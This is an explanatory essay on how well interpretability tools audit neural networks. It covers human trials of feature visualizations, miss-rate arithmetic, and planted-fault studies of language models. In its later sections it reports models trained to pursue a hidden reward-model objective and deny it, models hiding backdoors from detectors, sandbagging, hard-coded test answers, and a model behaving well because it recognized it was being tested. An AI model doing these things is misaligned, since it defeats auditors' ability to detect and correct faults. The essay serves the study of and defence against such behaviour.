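People shown synthetic images were right 68 percent of the time. Those shown photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images scored 66 to 67 percent. People who saw no reference images scored 60 percent, perhaps because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering a patch of sky. The synthetic images added about eight percentage points to the score without reference images, and their supposed advantage over photographs did not appear.

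These two studies used the same older network, Inception V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended the first task to nine networks, including a ResNet-50, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than the old one. Adversarial training made the synthetic images of a ResNet-50 clearly more helpful, but photographs still helped more.

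The task in these comparisons was as easy as possible, because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of a unit's range. The researchers then made it slightly harder for two networks by choosing photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with photographs, so people had learned what activates a unit most but little about how it responds to other images.

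### Spurious cues that nobody has mentioned

The participants in those trials knew exactly what to look for, but *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* includes a trial in which some did not. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: an attribution map, a list of influential training images, or scores for how much the network relies on named concepts.

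People who were not warned about a possible spurious cue gave a network that relied on one a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made them somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who were warned, the median fell to 2 with concept scores but stayed at 3 with attribution maps, so the warning was not enough to make the maps useful.

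The same researchers also compared maps by computer. They found that attribution methods often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the network didn't rely on the tag, which could lead an inspector to reject a sound network. When they compared faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, they concluded that the maps didn't reliably reveal the fault.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute this last conclusion. They tested the image similarity measure from the computer comparison on artificial maps. The similarity between faulty and normal networks was 0.991 for ideal maps, which put all the emphasis on the cue, and 0.996 for maps of pure noise. These scores are so close that the measure can hardly show whether a map contains useful information.

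They replaced it with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, computed Integrated Gradients maps for them, and trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart by their maps. They then tested it on maps from networks it had not seen. On one set of simple computer-generated shapes, it was right 72 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the cue. On another set, it was right at least 98 percent of the time, even when the image didn't contain the cue, its class was unrelated to the cue, and a person would see nothing obviously wrong with the map.

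This helps explain why Integrated Gradients detected all four of Denain and Steinhardt's spurious-cue networks from ordinary photographs, even though attribution maps helped people little in user studies. Software can detect traces of a fault in the maps that people miss. But the classifier of Cardozo and colleagues learned from 140 networks whose faults were already known, and an inspector who had such networks would probably already know the cue.

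### Do synthetic images travel through the network as photographs do?

Synthetic images may help so little because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used output neurons of Inception V1 because each is meant to respond to a known class, such as cats. They generated a feature visualization for each class, fed it back into the network, and recorded the activations in every layer.

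If the visualization shows what makes the network recognize a cat, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. For each layer, the researchers therefore computed three average correlations between activations: $s_{\text{vis}}$ between photographs and visualizations of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ between different photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ between photographs of different classes. They put the result on a common scale:

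$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a picture of something unrelated, such as a pizza or an aeroplane, would.

The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic cat can have unusual colours and textures. But the mismatch continues into middle layers that researchers have described as responding to parts of objects, where the network should process a good synthetic cat much as it processes a natural image of one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

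That conclusion is a little strong for a test of one network and one way of making visualizations. It also doesn't apply directly to caricatures, which are optimized to match a particular photograph's activations in a chosen layer. Still, the check suggests a plausible reason for the weak results in the human trials. An image can strongly excite the final neuron through processing that photographs seldom trigger, and people who studied such an image would learn little about how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualizations almost at will while hardly affecting how it classifies photographs.

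### What the theorem proves

The same paper asks whether a better optimizer could solve the problem. Its theorem grants feature visualization ideal conditions. Let $f$ be a unit whose activation, for any image $x$, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the optimizer finds the images that excite the unit most and least, and that the user also learns the activation for each:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

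The user then applies some rule $D$, as clever as they like, to predict the unit's activation for every other image. One simple rule is always to guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ and every rule $D$, there is another unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualization, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, such that

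$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

This holds even if the user knows that $f$ is a neural network, or that it came from ordinary training. A second theorem shows that the user can't be sure whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

An invented example with two pixels shows why. Suppose one unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, where each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both units are most active when both pixels are white and least active when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. The visualizations show which way to change each pixel to raise or lower the activation, but not how much each pixel contributes. If only the first pixel is white, the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second has an activation of 0.1.

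These units are very simple, and a real network leaves far more room for differences. The main results of Geirhos and colleagues give a full guarantee only for functions that are constant or straight lines in a single variable. A user who knows that a function changes very slowly from one image to the next can at least tell whether it is nearer its maximum or its minimum.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible images, including static that no camera would produce. Feature visualizations can still be informative in practice, as the 82 percent accuracy in the first human trial shows. But two networks can have identical visualizations and behave differently, so an inspector who finds nothing unusual in the pictures can't conclude from them alone that the network is normal.

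### Feature visualization as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise combining it with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. This seems the right way to read the evidence, because a suggestion doesn't have to be reliable if it is quick to test. Someone who suspects from a synthetic image that a spoon triggers the label "lawn mower" can check in a few minutes by pasting spoons into a hundred photographs and counting how often the label changes.

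Synthetic images can also give an inspector ideas that photographs can't. Casper and colleagues point out that methods based on a dataset can only describe how a network responds to features already in it. The human trials found that the photographs that most excite a unit are a better guide to its ordinary behaviour, but those photographs won't include a smiley emoji if the dataset has none. An optimizer can, in principle, produce the emoji from the network alone. But an inspector can only test ideas that the images suggest, and for the style triggers the images suggested nothing useful.

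Some researchers have tried to make the images more faithful. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs entered the 2024 competition with Prototype Generation, a type of feature visualization that places fewer constraints on how the image looks. They intend the images to follow more natural paths through the network, which the layer-by-layer check measures, but people may find them harder to recognize. Tagade and Rumbelow also found that maximizing a class's output tended to bring out the normal features of the class and hide subtler ones such as triggers. They changed the objective for the competition, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Casper and colleagues report that the pair identified three of the four secret triggers and mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree.

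## What the result implies for auditing AI systems

An auditor who inspects a network's internals usually hopes to find a fault that testing missed. Testing has already exposed the faults that lower test scores, and the developer has presumably fixed them or discarded the network. The remaining faults are subtle by definition, and the visualization methods that Denain and Steinhardt tested did worst on subtle faults, with the best method detecting seven of 14. A normal-looking picture is weak evidence that a network is sound if the method often produces such pictures of faulty networks. The strength of the evidence depends on the method's *miss rate*, the share of faulty networks that it fails to flag.

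### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,300 networks have passed all their tests and that 130 of them have a hidden fault. An auditor's method misses half of the faulty networks. It also flags one sound network in 13, as the detection rule in the experiment would by chance. The method flags 65 faulty networks and 90 sound ones, and it passes 65 faulty networks and 1,080 sound ones. A network that passes the audit still has a 5.7 percent chance of being faulty (65 out of 1,145), down from 10 percent before the audit.

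In general, if $m$ is the miss rate and $a$ is the rate of false alarms,

$$\text{odds of a fault after a clean result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1-a}$$

With these numbers the fraction is about 0.54, so a clean result roughly halves the odds that the network is faulty. To get the risk below 1 percent, the auditor would need a method that misses at most about 8 percent of faulty networks.

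A flag is more informative. Of the 155 flagged networks, 65 are faulty, so a flag raises the chance of a fault from 10 to 42 percent, which would justify a closer look. A method like this can be well worth running even if it gives no grounds for declaring a network safe.

Even the miss rate of one half is uncertain. If the 14 subtle models were a random sample of hidden faults, seven misses would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 23 to 77 percent. But the researchers chose which faults to plant, so the sample wasn't random. Caricatures caught every backdoor and no missing class, so a clean caricature is some evidence against a backdoor but perhaps none against a missing class. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect therefore can't tell which miss rate applies.

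Running several methods helps only if they miss different faults, but all five methods missed the same four of the 14 models. Each extra method also adds another chance of a false alarm on a sound network.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers have since run planted-fault tests on language models. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group secretly trained a faulty model and four teams tried to find out what was wrong with it.

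The fault concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, that these errors were real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this aim.

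The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the active features, and found one for errors in reward models. The researcher then used that feature to find the training documents that described the errors.

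Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence turned up the documents just as well as the autoencoder did. Finding them therefore did not require extracting something the model was concealing, although it first looked that way. The autoencoder did better at explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette, which is a harder question. A search for the recipe finds only other recipes, but the autoencoder revealed features for reward-model errors among those for cooking, and switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the behavior.

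One failure among four teams is not a reliable estimate of how often real audits would miss a fault, because these teams knew that something might be wrong and received an example of it. The three successful teams also had documents that spelled out the fault, which a real model may not come with.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation $h$ in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training reduces the error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. They tested the tool on the model from the 2025 game, with an AI agent as the auditor. Agents with the tool could identify the root cause without access to the training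 data, while sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text didn't help.

The descriptions can contain false details, although these usually fit the general theme of the text. The results also depend on the choice of layer, as they did for caricatures. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. They had also widened an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from internals. The change was reasonable because the old rule missed valid evidence, but it favors tools of this kind.

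### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Testing an auditing method on one faulty model can't show how often it misses faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, a secret geopolitical loyalty, or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalized confessions.

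The auditor was again an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The three best tools only query the model. One has it continue raw text outside the usual chat format, with a success rate of 58.0 percent. Another has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2 percent), and the third supplies the opening words of the model's answer (51.6 percent). In all three, a helper model writes many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat.

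Five other tools worked on the model's internals. They included sparse autoencoders and a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, a technique introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Two more altered the activations to make the model more forthcoming. The table shows how these five tools changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
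|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stricter method | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stricter method | 3.8 points lower |

The last two rows are discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a model's internals after it has learned not to disclose information. The researchers trained the models only against questioning, yet the tools that don't rely on questioning also stopped helping.

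The agent was part of the problem. On one model, which secretly hard-coded the answers to programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked only general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. Similarly, in the human trials on image models, people missed traces of a fault in attribution maps that software could find. Some tools did help, though. On one model that was hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, and 14 with the activation-reading language model. Two of the query-only tools each led to 15 successes.

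Even the best tool failed in 42 percent of runs, even though the agent had ten guesses per run and knew there was something to find. *AuditBench* also has no normal models among its 56 targets, so it can't show how often an auditor would flag one by mistake. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game that did include some. Two of its five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were harmless decoys. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

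### Comparing a model with its original

Denain and Steinhardt needed 12 normal networks for comparison, which an outside auditor rarely has. Auditors of language models often have a similar point of comparison, because many of these models are *fine-tuned*, meaning that a developer trained an existing base model further on a smaller dataset. If the base model is public, the auditor can compare the two models to see what changed.

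Kocher and colleagues do this with outputs alone. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They run the base model and the tuned model over ordinary web text, subtract the base model's scores from the tuned model's, and count which tokens gain most often. A model tuned on documents about baking may score "cake" slightly higher than the base model does, even in text unrelated to cake. On models with planted biases, a single pass turned up tokens related to about a third of the biases.

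In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on outputs, activations and weights, using five backdoors planted in a small model. The best method, which uses the change in the weights, placed a word that named the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor wouldn't. They also found that someone can train a model to hide a backdoor from a particular method, and no single method withstood both evasions they tried.

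Their most useful addition was a set of control models. For each backdoor, they tuned another copy of the base model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one case, a method had ranked the trigger near the top of its list for the backdoored model, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the control. The method had detected only that the model had seen the trigger in training.

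A base model therefore gives the auditor only part of what the 2022 test had, something like the numerator of the anomaly score but not the denominator. Even harmless tuning makes a model differ from its base, and an auditor with a single base model can't tell how large a harmless difference is. The controls do show this, but Petrowitsch and colleagues could build them only because they already knew the trigger.

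Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a reference model instead. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's everyday behavior, but it can't learn a response to a trigger that isn't in those prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most.

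This works very well on prompts that contain the trigger. For four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues planted themselves, such prompts scored between 7 and 204 standard deviations above harmless ones. Prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off scored only 0.5 to 3.7 above. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have only the weaker signal. The researchers also deliberately included test prompts on topics close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to contain.

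All of these comparisons have the same limitation as comparing against the 12 reference models. If the base model already had the fault, both models have it, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

### From planted faults to real ones

The detection figures for image classifiers don't carry over to language models. None of the audits described above used caricatures or the four attribution methods. An auditor can also question a language model at length, which the best tools in *AuditBench* depend on, whereas a classifier can only return a label. The reasoning about miss rates still applies to language models, because it doesn't depend on the kind of network or inspection.

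It is less clear how well planted faults represent faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, so their targets may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behavior developed gradually over a long training run. Kocher and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, an older method that compares activations got worse at identifying the subject of the tuning. Measured miss rates may therefore be too low. On the other hand, the *AuditBench* models were specifically trained not to confess, and an accidental fault might not have that protection.

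Interpretability tools have helped explain at least one real fault. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its activations, which suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The fault was already visible in the model's answers, so the tool didn't have to discover it. Nobody can calculate a miss rate for real hidden faults, because that would require a list of the faults that every audit has missed. For now, planted faults are the only practical way to estimate it.

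### The dispute over interpretability as an audit tool

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in a 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, that using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach. His critics replied that the failures of early methods are weak evidence about later ones.

The newer tests give each side some support. *AuditBench* supports Segerie, since clever querying of the models worked better than examining their internals. The model from the 2025 game supports the critics, since sparse autoencoders trained on generic text didn't help with it, but a newer tool trained on similar text did. That is only one model, however, and the critics' argument also applies to successes. If results for one method are weak evidence about the next, then every new method needs its own planted-fault test before anyone relies on it.

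Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for interpretability as a diagnostic test in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a medical scan with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. Such a scan would need a low miss rate across many kinds of fault, and none of the tests above comes close to showing one.

Interpretability can also help an audit without serving as the test itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent.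 The auditors still measured behavior, but access to the internals made the measurement more trustworthy. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also reports that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving safety problems directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, query-only tools' advantage in *AuditBench* may shrink,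 because they depend on what a model can be led to write. Lindsey argues that the trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations.
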